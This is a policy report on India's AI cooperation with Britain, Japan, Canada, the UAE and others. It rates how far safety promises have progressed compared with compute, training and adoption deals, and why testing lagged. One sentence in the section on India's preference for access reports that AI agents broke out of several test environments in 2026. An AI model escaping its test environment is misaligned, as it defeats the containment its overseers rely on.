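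Japan also has general research schemes that could pay for such work. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists four: LOTUS, which brings young Indian researchers to Japan; ASPIRE and SICORP, which support international research; and AI-ENGAGE, a programme with the United States, Australia and India on farming. The ministry doesn't give a funding amount or name a safety project for any of them. *Indo–Japanese Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (Kurihara and Kaur, 2026), a brief from an Indian think tank, recommends that the two countries concentrate on computing infrastructure and healthcare, and doesn't include testing among its priorities.

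The Canadian agreements are more numerous and less specific. Canada and India concluded 24 education-related memoranda around Mark Carney's visit, according to Skill Reporter's *India-Canada Talent Mobility*. The Prime Minister of Canada's list of outcomes describes the ones on AI. The University of Toronto and the Indian Institute of Science will work together on AI research and education, and Toronto's centre for AI in medicine will take part. A second Toronto agreement, with the Jio Institute, covers AI and management. McGill University and the Jubilant Bhartia Foundation plan a centre in India built around a master's course for 200 students a year. None of these entries mentions safety or gives a research budget, although researchers could study safety under any of the agreements.

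The same list helps date the trilateral memorandum with Australia. By March 2026 the three governments had finished the text but had not yet signed it, which fits Australia's publication of an overview in July.

The Indian and French governments have discussed AI policy. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable* describes a closed-door meeting in Bengaluru on 25 January 2025 and a second in Paris on 10 February, alongside the summit there. Officials and outside experts attended, and the Paris session lasted an hour and a half. Such talks may help researchers find partners, but they aren't joint research. They also don't show whether India funds AI safety work with France or the EU through ordinary science programmes.

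The United States and India also have an AI research initiative, USIAI, run by the Indo-U.S. Science and Technology Forum. Kurihara and Kaur say it focuses on research cooperation and training an AI workforce. They credit American cooperation in general with helping India lay the foundations of responsible AI governance, but they don't name a joint safety project that did so.

The table places the main research promises on the four-stage scale.

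| Project | Public sum | What it studies | Furthest stage the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–India challenges and platform on AI bias | None given | Safety | Announced |
| Alan Turing Institute and Indian centres, with expert report | None given | Areas for cooperation | Announced |
| UK–India Joint Centre for AI | None given | Trustworthy AI in four sectors | Activity under way, on a minister's word |
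| UK–India telecoms centre | £24m over four years | Applications and cybersecurity | Machinery set up |
| Joint awards on animal disease and natural hazards | £17.4m | Neither AI safety nor AI as such | Activity under way |
| Responsible AI UK and IIT Madras workshop | None given for projects | Responsible AI | Machinery set up |
| Disseqt AI and CRED pilot | None given | Safety of AI agents | Announced |
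| IIT Bombay, BharatGen and National Institute of Informatics | None given | Language models for science | Announced |
| Toronto and Indian Institute of Science | None given | AI, including medicine | Announced |

The projects with the largest public sums are the least related to AI safety. This table may underrepresent small university projects that nobody announced, because projects are easier to follow when they have funding and a published list of winners.

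### Sharing data on medical AI

India's clearest commitment to share safety information is in healthcare. On 4 September 2025 it joined the Global Regulatory Network run by HealthAI, an international agency for responsible AI in health. HealthAI (2025) describes a three-way memorandum with IndiaAI and a research institute for digital health under the Indian Council of Medical Research. The UK had joined in June as the first member, followed by Singapore. HealthAI planned to start with ten "pioneer" countries.

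Members are supposed to share lessons, develop standards together and warn each other early about new risks. They also get access to a global directory of registered AI health tools. The warnings would be the most valuable part for safety. For example, a British hospital might find that an AI system for reading chest X-rays misses tuberculosis on images from one type of portable scanner. If a clinic in Bihar used the same system and scanner, a warning that named the product, the fault and the scanner would let Indian doctors check their results within days. Without it, they might have to wait for a research paper.

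This works only if the person who receives the warning in India can act on it. India's medical device regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, isn't one of the three parties to the memorandum. The two Indian signatories are a research institute and a government AI programme. They could pass a warning to the regulator or to hospitals, but the announcement doesn't specify who would take this extra step.

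With the agreement signed, data sharing on medical AI has reached the "machinery set up" stage. HealthAI published its announcement on the day India signed, so the announcement couldn't have recorded any exchange. To show that the promise has reached the next stage, an outsider would need to find a warning that India had sent or received, or Indian products listed in the directory. Either may be hard to find, because the directory is a benefit for members and regulators often keep early warnings confidential until they have confirmed the fault.

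The subject is also narrow. A network of health regulators would notice a faulty diagnostic tool but has no obvious reason to check whether a general chatbot helps with fraud. Still, if India and Singapore can agree on what a warning about a medical system should contain, they could use much of the same form for warnings about a language model that a bank has deployed.

### AIKosh, incident reports and test data

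Japan's development agency, JICA, helps MeitY with technical and operational matters, including the development of AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's platform for sharing datasets. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not state a sum or list any finished work. It groups this support with data centres and a data platform for the state of Telangana. JICA also backs a transport data platform in Delhi and elsewhere, and a forestry data platform in places such as West Bengal.

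JICA's support for AIKosh is foreign help with sharing data inside India. If JICA's engineers improve AIKosh's search page, an Indian start-up can find crop data more easily, but no safety data has passed between India and Japan. The support would count as safety data sharing if, for example, Japan's safety institute uploaded a Japanese test of harmful requests and an Indian university translated it into Tamil and returned the results.

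A public platform would suit only some of this material, because developers could train their models on the test questions, and the scores would then mean little. The two institutes could publish fifty sample questions on AIKosh, so that outsiders could judge the quality of the test, and keep five hundred others on a restricted server.

India could also exchange incident reports. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras has written a discussion paper on an incident reporting framework for India. IIT Madras lists it with a tool for evaluating chatbots automatically and IndiCASA, a dataset for detecting bias in language models in an Indian setting. All three could help a foreign partner. For example, a British tester who knows little about caste could use IndiCASA to look for prejudices that a test written in London would probably miss.

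They are Indian outputs, however, and a joint project would need a partner that used them. For incident reports, the partners would first have to agree on what to count. If an AI agent in a banking app sends a customer to a fake payment page, one country might file the case as ordinary fraud while the other files it as an AI incident. Their totals would then differ even if such cases were equally common in both. A framework that covers only India can settle what India counts, but India would still have to negotiate common definitions with each partner.

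### Secondments and general mobility

A secondment between safety institutes would be a small arrangement but very useful in practice. An Indian engineer who spent six months at the British institute would learn things that test reports leave out, such as how to tell when a model failed because the test computer was broken. A British tester in India could learn how Hindi speakers mix in English words and why that causes an AI judge to make mistakes. Both would also return home with contacts at the other institute.

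None of the agreements, official lists and ministerial statements on India discussed here records such a secondment. The documents from Britain, Japan and Canada, the three partners with the most to report on research or mobility, name no person, post or host institute. One visiting engineer could have gone unreported, but an exchange is less likely because India's institute hasn't publicly named any staff it could send.

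Narayan's comments in Delhi on 3 December 2026 suggest that the British government also sees most of this work as still to come. In an interview reported in WebIndia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026), the minister called AI security the partnership's third priority, after semiconductors and AI adoption, and said, "I think we can do a lot more together." The interview mentions British AI in cancer screening and defence, and a new scheme to link companies, but no joint project on AI security.

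The existing mobility schemes are much larger than a secondment programme would be, and have other purposes. Japan's goal of inviting 500 Indian AI professionals by 2030 dates from a meeting of the two countries' foreign ministers in January 2026. Counted from then to the end of 2030, that is an average of 100 people a year. The prime ministers' July statement doesn't give the number who had arrived or define a highly skilled AI professional. Without a definition, officials could reach 500 sooner by counting software engineers who work with AI only occasionally.

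According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 500 people would come through joint research, internships and jobs, and the aim is to strengthen ties between Japanese companies and Indian talent. Some of them might test models for safety, but Japan would meet the goal even if all of them joined companies to build products.

Canada's main scheme has firmer terms. The All India Council for Technical Education and Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that arranges research internships, will send 300 Indian students a year to Canadian universities for three years. The internships last 12 weeks and are free for students, and the first group goes in 2027. The Prime Minister of Canada's list doesn't limit the subject, which can be anything from engineering to the humanities. In total, 900 students will do about 208 years of research. If one in a hundred chose AI safety, nine students would work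 on it for 12 weeks each.

Canadian students and researchers will go to India under a $10 million scholarship programme. Skill Reporter lists AI among their subjects, along with clean hydrogen, climate resilience, trade and sustainable development. Whether any of them will study AI risks depends on the individual projects.

Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, supports fellowships that have brought Indian scientists to Imperial's London campus. Johns names two of them. Anjana Badrinarayanan, from the National Centre for Biological Sciences, uses AI in molecular biology, and Anubhab Khan studies the genetics of wild animals. Their subject isn't safety and no state arranged the exchange, but these few details are enough for a reader to check who went, where they work and what they do there.

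Cost is unlikely to prevent a similar arrangement between safety institutes. If a year in London cost ₹60 lakh (₹6 million, or about $72,000) per person, sending two engineers would cost ₹1.2 crore, under a third of the average yearly allocation for Safe & Trusted AI. Deciding what a visitor could see would be harder. The British institute has to protect developers' secrets, so an Indian engineer might be limited to open models and published tests. That would still cover much of what India needs for a multilingual joint test.

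## Compute, skills and adoption projects

When a parliamentary committee asked MeitY about India's foreign partnerships on AI, the ministry named companies, foundations, Japan's aid agency and a start-up programme in Paris, but no foreign safety institute. Most of these partnerships concern computing power, training or the use of AI in business. Their progress can help show whether slow delivery is specific to safety or common to India's AI promises.

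### The ministry's list of partners

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked about collaborations with other countries and international organisations in "AI development, funding and R&D". MeitY replied that the key partnerships included memoranda with Intel, Microsoft, Meta, the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the Gates Foundation, IBM, Data.org, OpenAI and Wadhwani AI. MeitY said the partnerships would help India build its own applications and datasets, train people, do research and support start-ups, with the overall aim of "tech sovereignty". JICA is the only foreign government body on the list, and Wadhwani AI is an Indian non-profit.

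The question didn't mention safety, so officials may have left out a safety partner as off-topic. The list also ends with "etc." and omits the UK–India Technology Security Initiative, which the two governments launched before the committee began taking evidence. It could also omit contacts with a foreign safety institute.

The omission is therefore weak evidence that no such contacts existed, but better evidence that the ministry did not count a safety institute among its main partners. In its replies, the ministry mentions partnerships between the IndiaAI Safety Institute and foreign institutes only in the future tense.

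Some of the listed partners had produced something by then. Meta worked with the IndiaAI Mission to set up Srijan, a centre for generative AI at IIT Jodhpur. Intel and India's Central Board of Secondary Education offer a free online AI course that has reached over 3 million people, though "reached" could mean that they finished the course or only opened it. AIKosh, the data platform that JICA supports, had more than 1,000 datasets and 200 models.

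### Computing power from Japan, the UAE and the United States

The four stages of delivery apply to these projects with a small adjustment. A supercomputer reaches the last stage when Indian users have run jobs on it, and a training scheme reaches it when someone has published how many people it trained.

Jiji Press' *Japan, India Sign Memorandum on AI Development* (2026) reports that Japan's industry ministry (METI) and MeitY signed a memorandum on 26 June. Under it, Japan would give India access to a supercomputer built for AI development and managed by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. In return, Japan would get help with its shortage of software engineers. The signing seems to have taken longer than planned, since Jiji Press' *Japan, India to Sign MOU on AI Cooperation* (2026) had reported that it was expected at the New Delhi summit in February.

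India's Ministry of External Affairs lists a memorandum between the IndiaAI Mission and GENIAC, METI's programme for developers of generative AI. The ministry says the memorandum offers "support for joint projects through access to computing resources", but doesn't name a supercomputer. This is probably the memorandum that Jiji Press reported, because the same two ministries are behind both. If so, an Indian university might need a Japanese partner to use the supercomputer.

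A web search in early December 2026 found no report of Indian use, so the offer still counts as "announced". A call for Indian teams to apply, with the number of processor hours available, would be a step towards delivery. Researchers often thank a supercomputer's operator in their papers, so regular use should eventually show up there.

The United Arab Emirates has made a more specific offer. In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) announced a supercomputer in India with a peak speed of 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations per second. The partners are G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group; Cerebras, an American chip company; Mohamed bin Zayed University; and India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). MeitY told the committee that two existing Indian systems, AIRAWAT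 and Param Siddhi, have a combined speed of 0.41 exaflops. The new machine would be almost twenty times as fast, if both figures use the same numerical precision.

The February announcement gave no installation date for the supercomputer, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy 8 exaflop AI supercomputer in India*. Verdict reports that in May, G42 and the Indian government signed the commercial terms and a plan for installing and running 64 Cerebras systems. G42 will install, operate and maintain the supercomputer with C-DAC, and all data will stay under Indian jurisdiction, according to Middle East AI News' *G42, India finalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy*.

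By May the project had reached "machinery set up", since the partners had agreed on terms and an operator. They signed the terms about three months after the announcement. However, the Lowy Institute's *An AI agenda for the India-Australia partnership* calls the project a single transaction with no standing framework, so a second machine would probably need a new negotiation.

India's arrangement with the United States is mostly permission to buy chips, and the rules have kept changing. According to the Lowy Institute, one American rule would have capped India's purchases, but Washington scrapped it in May 2025 before it took effect. A draft rule in February 2026 would have required case-by-case approval for almost every advanced AI chip exported from the United States, but the US government shelved it a month later. The Lowy Institute judges that India's access is good for now. Future changes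 could also affect the Emirati project, because Cerebras is an American company.

The main American promise on infrastructure was the TRUST roadmap, due by the end of 2025. The sources used here contain no evidence of progress on it after the announcement.

India has done better at acquiring computing power through its own programme. The IndiaAI Mission aimed for at least 10,000 graphics processors and had 38,231 available by March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The number of projects approved for subsidised computing then rose from 190 to 237 by August.

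Actual use is harder to judge. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that the government had approved 9.3 million processor hours by August, enough to run all 38,231 processors for only about ten days. Either much of the capacity was idle, or the figure leaves out some large users, such as the companies building Indian models.

### Training and start-ups

Microsoft's memorandum with IndiaAI has the clearest target of any of these agreements. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence's potential* (8 January 2025) announced that the company would train 500,000 people "by 2026", including students, teachers, developers, officials and women entrepreneurs. Microsoft would also set up AI laboratories in 20 training centres across ten states and offer computing credits and mentoring to up to 1,000 start-ups.

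Microsoft's *Micro-degree, macro impact* reports a much higher total of over 5.6 million Indians trained since January 2025. This covers all of the company's training in India, and there doesn't seem to be a separate figure for the memorandum. India Weekly (2025) quotes Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's president for India and South Asia, mentioning the 500,000 target alongside the company's wider goal of training 10 million people in five years.

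Still, Microsoft has probably met the target. Only 9% of the 5.6 million trainees would need to fall under the memorandum, and the groups it lists cover many of the people who take such courses. Even if Microsoft counted enrolments rather than completions, enough people would probably have finished. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* gives about 130,000 enrolments and 80,000 completions for YUVA AI for All, an Indian government course. At the same completion rate, about 3.4 million of Microsoft's trainees would have finished.

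Microsoft counts 5.6 million people as trained, but that total doesn't measure how much they learned. Microsoft and India's skills ministry also run a one-year, 1,600-hour course in programming, data science and generative AI. Just over 350 students have taken it, or about one in 16,000 of the people Microsoft counts. Most of the others presumably had much shorter training. At one of the institutes offering the course, in Indore, almost 90% of students found jobs through campus recruitment.

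In February 2026 Microsoft doubled its wider goal to 20 million people by the end of 2030, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026). No comparable update exists for the memorandum's own target, so the promise counts as "activity under way", although Microsoft has probably kept it.

The Paris start-up programme was much smaller. The IndiaAI Mission arranged for ten Indian start-ups to spend four months at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, on a programme designed by the business school HEC Paris. MeitY told the committee that the selected companies had completed the programme, but didn't name them or report whether any had found European customers, which was the purpose of going. The ministry had promised a four-month programme for ten companies and reports that it took place, so the project reaches the last stage, based on the ministry's own account.

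Canada's recent agreements also centre on skills and business. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to Republic of India* (2026) reports that eight Canadian universities had advanced 11 memoranda with Indian partners within a few months. During the New Delhi summit, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, watched the University of Waterloo sign two of them, with Tata Consultancy Services and the online education company upGrad.

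While in New Delhi, Solomon made a safety announcement that wasn't about India. He said Canada intended to work with LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI systems that are safe by design.

### Matching companies and running pilots

Besides computing resources, the GENIAC memorandum provides for introductions between Indian and Japanese companies and webinars on "AI policies and challenges". Jiji Press reports that the two governments will also help companies enter each other's markets. The webinars could cover safety, but the published descriptions don't require it.

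*今次機会に日印間で交換された覚書等一覧*, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of documents the two countries exchanged, names the IndiaAI division under MeitY and METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau as responsible for the memorandum. But the published descriptions don't give a number of events, a budget or a deadline, so the two offices could satisfy the memorandum by holding a single webinar.

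The Japanese and Indian governments held their first AI Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai on 21 April 2026. The agenda covered language models, joint research, exchanges between universities and industry, and data centres, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Japan-India Cooperation Takes Off*. The meeting was useful preparation, but it doesn't show that any company has found a partner or any researcher has used a Japanese computer.

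Britain's pilots are more specific about who will do what. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced four winners of the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, a competition that pairs British AI products with Indian companies. Besides Disseqt AI's work with CRED on testing AI agents, there are three commercial trials:

| British company | Indian partner | What they will try |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Infosys | AI agents for finance and other regulated sectors |
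| Vortex IQ | HCL Technology | Finding money that a company has earned but failed to collect |
| Network Science | HCL Technology (printed as "HLC") | Connecting more than 100 business systems to several AI models |

All four projects were only days old in early December, so their lack of results doesn't yet indicate whether they will succeed. The commercial trials should be fairly easy to judge later because success would give the companies a simple figure to advertise, such as the amount recovered in unpaid bills with Vortex IQ's tool.

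### The access charter and the use-case repository

The New Delhi summit produced two main initiatives for spreading the benefits of AI. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to basic AI resources and supports innovation suited to local needs. The Global AI Impact Commons, the repository of use cases that Abhishek Singh had promised, is meant to help other countries copy or expand successful uses of AI.

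In the summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the countries describe both initiatives as voluntary and "take note of" them. In diplomatic texts, taking note of something usually means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The wording on the Trusted AI Commons, the repository of safety tools, is slightly more supportive, because the countries "recognize" its development.

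The 12 documents in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* include the charter and a framework for the safety repository, but no separate document for the use-case repository. A web search in early December 2026 found no usage figures for the charter or the use-case repository, so both are best treated as "announced". However, the declaration describes the use-case repository as a working platform, so a first version may already exist.

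Delivery would be easy to recognise. Under the charter, for example, India could let a Kenyan university rent processors at the subsidised Indian price and publish how many hours the university used. For the repository, a health ministry in Ghana could report that it had adapted an Indian system for screening X-rays and that 40 clinics were using it. India could start on the first without waiting for another government, because it already runs the processor scheme.

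Some critics doubt that this kind of summit benefits developing countries as much as its language suggests. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, describe a continuing trend of these countries offering their resources, land and access to their populations to help AI companies grow. They find this exchange especially stark in Pax Silica. Figures on who uses the charter and the repository would help show whether developing countries also gain access to AI in return.

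### Slow delivery at home

India's domestic AI programme also has a gap between announcement and delivery. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models: 12 for large multimodal models, which handle more than text, and eight for small language models. Selecting a proposal doesn't mean the government has signed a contract with the developer or supplied any processors.

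At least five of the developers have launched models. Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket did so at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Construction World. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports a launch by a fifth developer on 26 November. Gan AI, which MeitY listed among the first four companies to start work, is not among the five, but it may have launched a model separately.

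The government is set to take a 1% to 2% stake in Sarvam in connection with the startup's subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the article's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, at least six times the five-year budget for Safe & Trusted AI.

Training facilities follow a similar pattern. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reports that the government has approved 543 data and AI laboratories in vocational colleges and polytechnics. MeitY's list of the Mission's first-year achievements for the committee included only 27 laboratories, which the ministry said it was still "establishing". The two figures may cover different sets of colleges, so they don't give a completion rate. Student fellowships have progressed faster,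 rising from just over 200 in the first year to 686.

On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that a consultation paper would come out within a month. By 6 December the paper still hadn't been published, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

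These delays weaken the case that slow progress on safety reflects neglect of safety in particular. The ministry missed its own one-month deadline, so it might take years to organise a joint test even if it wanted one.

### Safety promises against the rest

The table lists the promises in this section beside India's main safety promises. It leaves out schemes with no foreign partner and agreements between universities. It counts the Disseqt AI pilot as a safety promise and the other three British pilots together as one adoption promise.

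| Furthest stage the evidence supports | Compute, skills, adoption and inclusion | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | TRUST roadmap; GENIAC memorandum and Japanese supercomputer; three British pilots; access charter; use-case repository | US–India benchmarks; UK–India bias challenges; Japan–India evaluation clause; Australia–Canada–India work on risks; companies' multilingual evaluations; Microsoft's evaluation metrics; Disseqt AI pilot; San Francisco security group |
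| Machinery set up | Emirati supercomputer; Meta's centre at IIT Jodhpur | HealthAI's warning network; Trusted AI Commons |
| Activity under way | Microsoft's training; JICA's support for AIKosh | UK–India Joint Centre for AI |
| Output published | Paris start-up programme | None |

Three of the ten promises on compute, skills, adoption and inclusion reached at least "activity under way", compared with one of the eleven on safety. But many date from 2026 and have had little time to progress. Among the promises made before 2026, three of five in the first group and one of five on safety reached that stage.

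That difference could easily be due to chance. If the four older promises that progressed were spread at random among the ten, the first group would include three or more of them about 26% of the time. The ratings also depend on some judgement calls. The UK–India centre is counted as progress because of a minister's statement that doesn't identify any safety project, so a stricter count would leave no safety promises among those that progressed. It could also exclude JICA's support for AIKosh, because it isn't clear how much of the platform JICA helped to build.

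Results in the first group vary, with the best coming from training and start-up support. The access charter and the use-case repository have produced no more than most safety promises, and there is no evidence that an Indian user has run anything on the Japanese or Emirati machines. Some other opportunities have not led to any promises. The Lowy Institute notes that Australia is building more data centres than it can fill while India can't meet its own demand, but that the two governments have largely neglected the subject. It also proposes shared tests of AI models in Indian languages, which it thinks would cost comparatively little.

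Governments and companies clearly announce other kinds of cooperation more often than safety cooperation. Seven of the eight items in Microsoft's memorandum concern skills, start-ups, applications, models or data, and one concerns safety. Three of the four British pilots are commercial, and one of the seven subject headings in the New Delhi declaration is about security and trust. Even if every promise were equally likely to be kept, India would therefore end up with many more training courses than safety tests.

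Microsoft's memorandum also allows the fairest single comparison of training and safety promises, because the same two parties made both on the same day. They gave the training promise a number and a date. In the safety item, they agreed to create "frameworks, standards, and evaluation metrics for responsible AI development" and support the founding of an Indian safety institute, without saying how many metrics they would write or when. Modi announced the institute's launch a month later, but that doesn't show what Microsoft contributed. The company has since reported training 5.6 million people, but the only evidence on the metrics is the memorandum itself.

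## Why compute, talent and inclusion came before frontier model testing

India's partners offered it processors, courses and company pilots far more often than model tests, and there are at least five plausible explanations. India's government may have cared more about getting and using AI than testing it. It may have lacked the money and staff to be a useful testing partner. It may have had little to bargain with, since no leading developer is Indian. Its partners may have lost interest in safety. Or India's dependence on foreign chips may have made everything else a lower priority.

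Several of these explanations could be true together, and some reinforce each other. A government that doesn't want to test models won't hire testers, so a few years later it can't test them even if it changes its mind. But the explanations lead to different expectations about which agreements India would sign, how similar countries would fare, and when the pattern would begin.

### A preference for access

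The earliest evidence of this preference dates from December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, when India chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an alliance of 29 countries. The partnership's ministers agreed on the need for "equitable access to resources" and for skills and infrastructure. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, reports that people in those negotiations thought access to compute was at least as important as safety and risks, the issues they saw as the main focus of Britain and the United States. The account is second-hand and names nobody, but it dates the preference to before the IndiaAI Mission, its budget and the safety institute.

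MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint" and, last, one that groups safety with resilience and sustainability. In a message in the guidelines, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, writes that they turn "India's core commitment to inclusion" into measures against algorithmic bias and harm to vulnerable groups. This view of safety starts with the people AI might harm and gives no particular priority to the most capable models. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, the government still saw no reason to slow its AI efforts. According to Business Standard, it argued that it was focusing on applications and on models suited to people's needs.

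Some Indian researchers outside government agree. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, in the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues, call the debate over the capabilities of large language models important but "not the most relevant for the Global South". They would rather know which AI systems have already helped farmers, students or patients, and whether another country could copy them.

The best-known evidence for this preference is Tejas Bharadwaj's count of the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration, which appears in the same collection.

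| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The count doesn't show whether India left out "safety" because it didn't care for the subject or because it wanted the United States and Britain to sign. The New Delhi text had to suit 92 countries, including these two, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Bharadwaj treats their signatures as a success for India in balancing different approaches to AI. Nine of the 15 references to "safety" had also gone before the New Delhi summit, although India had some influence over the Paris meeting as its co-chair.

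Suppose a host with little interest in safety would drop the word 80% of the time, and a host that cared about safety but wanted American support would drop it 60% of the time. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should then, after seeing the word dropped, favor the uninterested host by only four to three. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would probably give a similar result, because both kinds of host had a good reason to drop the word.

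Bharadwaj also reports that the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons". This was apparently the repository that the declaration calls the Trusted AI Commons. If so, the negotiators kept the tools but dropped "safety" from the name.

India's preference for access over model testing was either weaker than the official language suggests or already changing by July 2026. Canada's agreements are consistent with such a preference, since Canada agreed to model evaluation with Australia but not with India. But a settled preference should also have kept testing out of India's later agreements, and in July 2026 India and Japan included model evaluation in their joint statement. That same month, Indian officials were asking for access to Mythos so that they could stress-test their own systems.

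### Too few testers

People who work on AI safety in India tend to blame a shortage of capacity. Ravindran and Joshi want more independent inspectors, tiered rules on who may use AI systems, and mandatory incident reporting. The rules and reporting would also need staff. A theoretical physicist at the University of North Carolina, in The Pioneer's opinion article *India risks becoming an AI rule-taker unless it builds standards fast*, credits India with "world-class talent" but finds no unified safety standards or audit framework. On this view, India lacks an institution for its engineers to work in.

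Cost matters as well. Bharadwaj notes that evaluating models is expensive and that large companies and state-backed institutes do most of it. Bharadwaj proposes that the 2027 Geneva summit discuss a shared body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund. The body would audit models for everyone and let developing countries use its tools.

India's safety budget is only 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The government chose that share, so it is evidence of low priority as much as of low capacity.

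A bigger problem with this explanation is that governments short of something usually ask for help with it. India sought help with processors from Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and with AI skills from Microsoft. It was also short of people who can test models, and could have asked Britain or Singapore to train twenty of them at little cost. None of the ten agreements compared earlier specifically provides for this. A shortage of testers therefore can't be the whole reason, although a ministry without any evaluators may also lack anyone who would think to ask for such training.

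Lack of capacity better explains why India made slow progress on its few safety promises than why it made so few. India could have contributed test questions, as Kenya did, or borrowed researchers from other institutions, as Australia did.

### A country without a frontier developer

Arun (2025), in *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, argues that India will have serious influence in the debate over AI's dangers only if it produces cutting-edge models of its own. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say, more mildly, that because India isn't yet advancing the frontier, it has more immediate reason to focus on spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences. Arun's claim is about influence and the analysts' is about need, so either could be true without the other.

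Australia, Singapore and Japan are a fair test of the claim about influence. None of them has a developer comparable to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but all three have taken part in the network's joint tests. Mohanty and Bharadwaj also list them among the ten countries that signed the network's founding statement in Seoul.

Kenya's membership is harder to reconcile with Arun's argument than that of the other three, which are rich countries with close ties to Washington. Kenya is much poorer and has no leading developer. It wasn't among the Seoul signatories but is now one of the network's ten members, so a country could join later without a frontier company. It is unclear whether India ever asked to join or was invited.

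The explanation is more convincing for pre-release tests. These need the developer's consent, and the most important developers are American. An Indian company at the frontier would have given the government at least one developer it could easily call in for a meeting.

India has some power over foreign companies, though. It is a very large market, and 13 Indian and foreign developers signed the voluntary New Delhi commitments. The government also buys AI. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reports that the government plans to approve a list of firms that could compete for contracts from its departments. It could require an independent test in, say, Hindi and Tamil before adding a firm to the list. A company that wanted to supply tax offices and hospitals would have a good reason to agree. If India hasn't used this kind of pressure,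 the lack of a national champion can't be the reason.

### Partners that turned towards security

Bharadwaj describes how India's main potential testing partners changed course in 2025. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security. The American vice-president warned in a speech there that too much European regulation could hold back innovation. Days later Britain renamed its safety institute a security institute. In June the United States reorganised its own institute to prioritise national security and take a more pro-innovation approach. In New Delhi the following February, the American delegation strongly rejected any mechanism for the global governance of AI.

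This turn may have contributed to India's lack of joint tests, although Bharadwaj doesn't blame it. Britain's safety promises to India did thin out after February 2025. Its July 2024 plan for joint challenges on AI bias was missing from the list of first-year results. But the American promise faded earlier, which suggests that the turn wasn't the main cause. The 2023 plan for common benchmarks was already missing from the June 2024 fact sheet, when Joe Biden was still president and the American institute still had "safety" in its name.

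The turn didn't end joint testing either. The network ran its most ambitious test in July 2025, Britain signed its memorandum with Australia in May 2026, and the United States is still a member of the network. In New Delhi, Washington objected to global governance, which two institutes don't need in order to test a model together.

This explanation fits better when narrowed to particular kinds of risk. According to Bharadwaj, the institutes used to focus on bias and freedom of speech but now test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Most of the IndiaAI Mission's eight safety projects are about bias, fairness and privacy. In 2026 they would have been much more useful to a team studying whether a loan model treats castes differently than to a British team seeking help with a hacking test, but fewer teams were looking for help with bias.

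Even this explanation is incomplete, because partners evidently still had a use for what India could best provide. In July 2025 the network was still testing agents in nine languages, including Hindi, which Singapore supplied.

Like its partners, India has shifted its language towards security. Bharadwaj reads the New Delhi declaration as a move from safety to "secure and trusted AI", and the San Francisco Declaration that India signed in November 2026 proposes a working group on security. India and its partners may find it easier to agree on a hacking test now than in 2024.

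### Chips, autonomy and dependence

India's officials want what they call "tech sovereignty", but the country is far from achieving it. Adarsh Ranjan, another contributor to the Carnegie India collection, writes that India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. At the New Delhi summit, companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment, and the government set a target of 100,000 graphics processors by the end of 2026. When ministers have sums this large to discuss with foreign counterparts, they might never get to model evaluation.

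*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) compares India with the United Arab Emirates and concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. Konark Bhandari, also in the Carnegie India collection, suggests that India live with partial dependence by finding bottlenecks in the hardware supply chain, such as packaging and testing finished processors, and becoming good enough at them to gain bargaining power.

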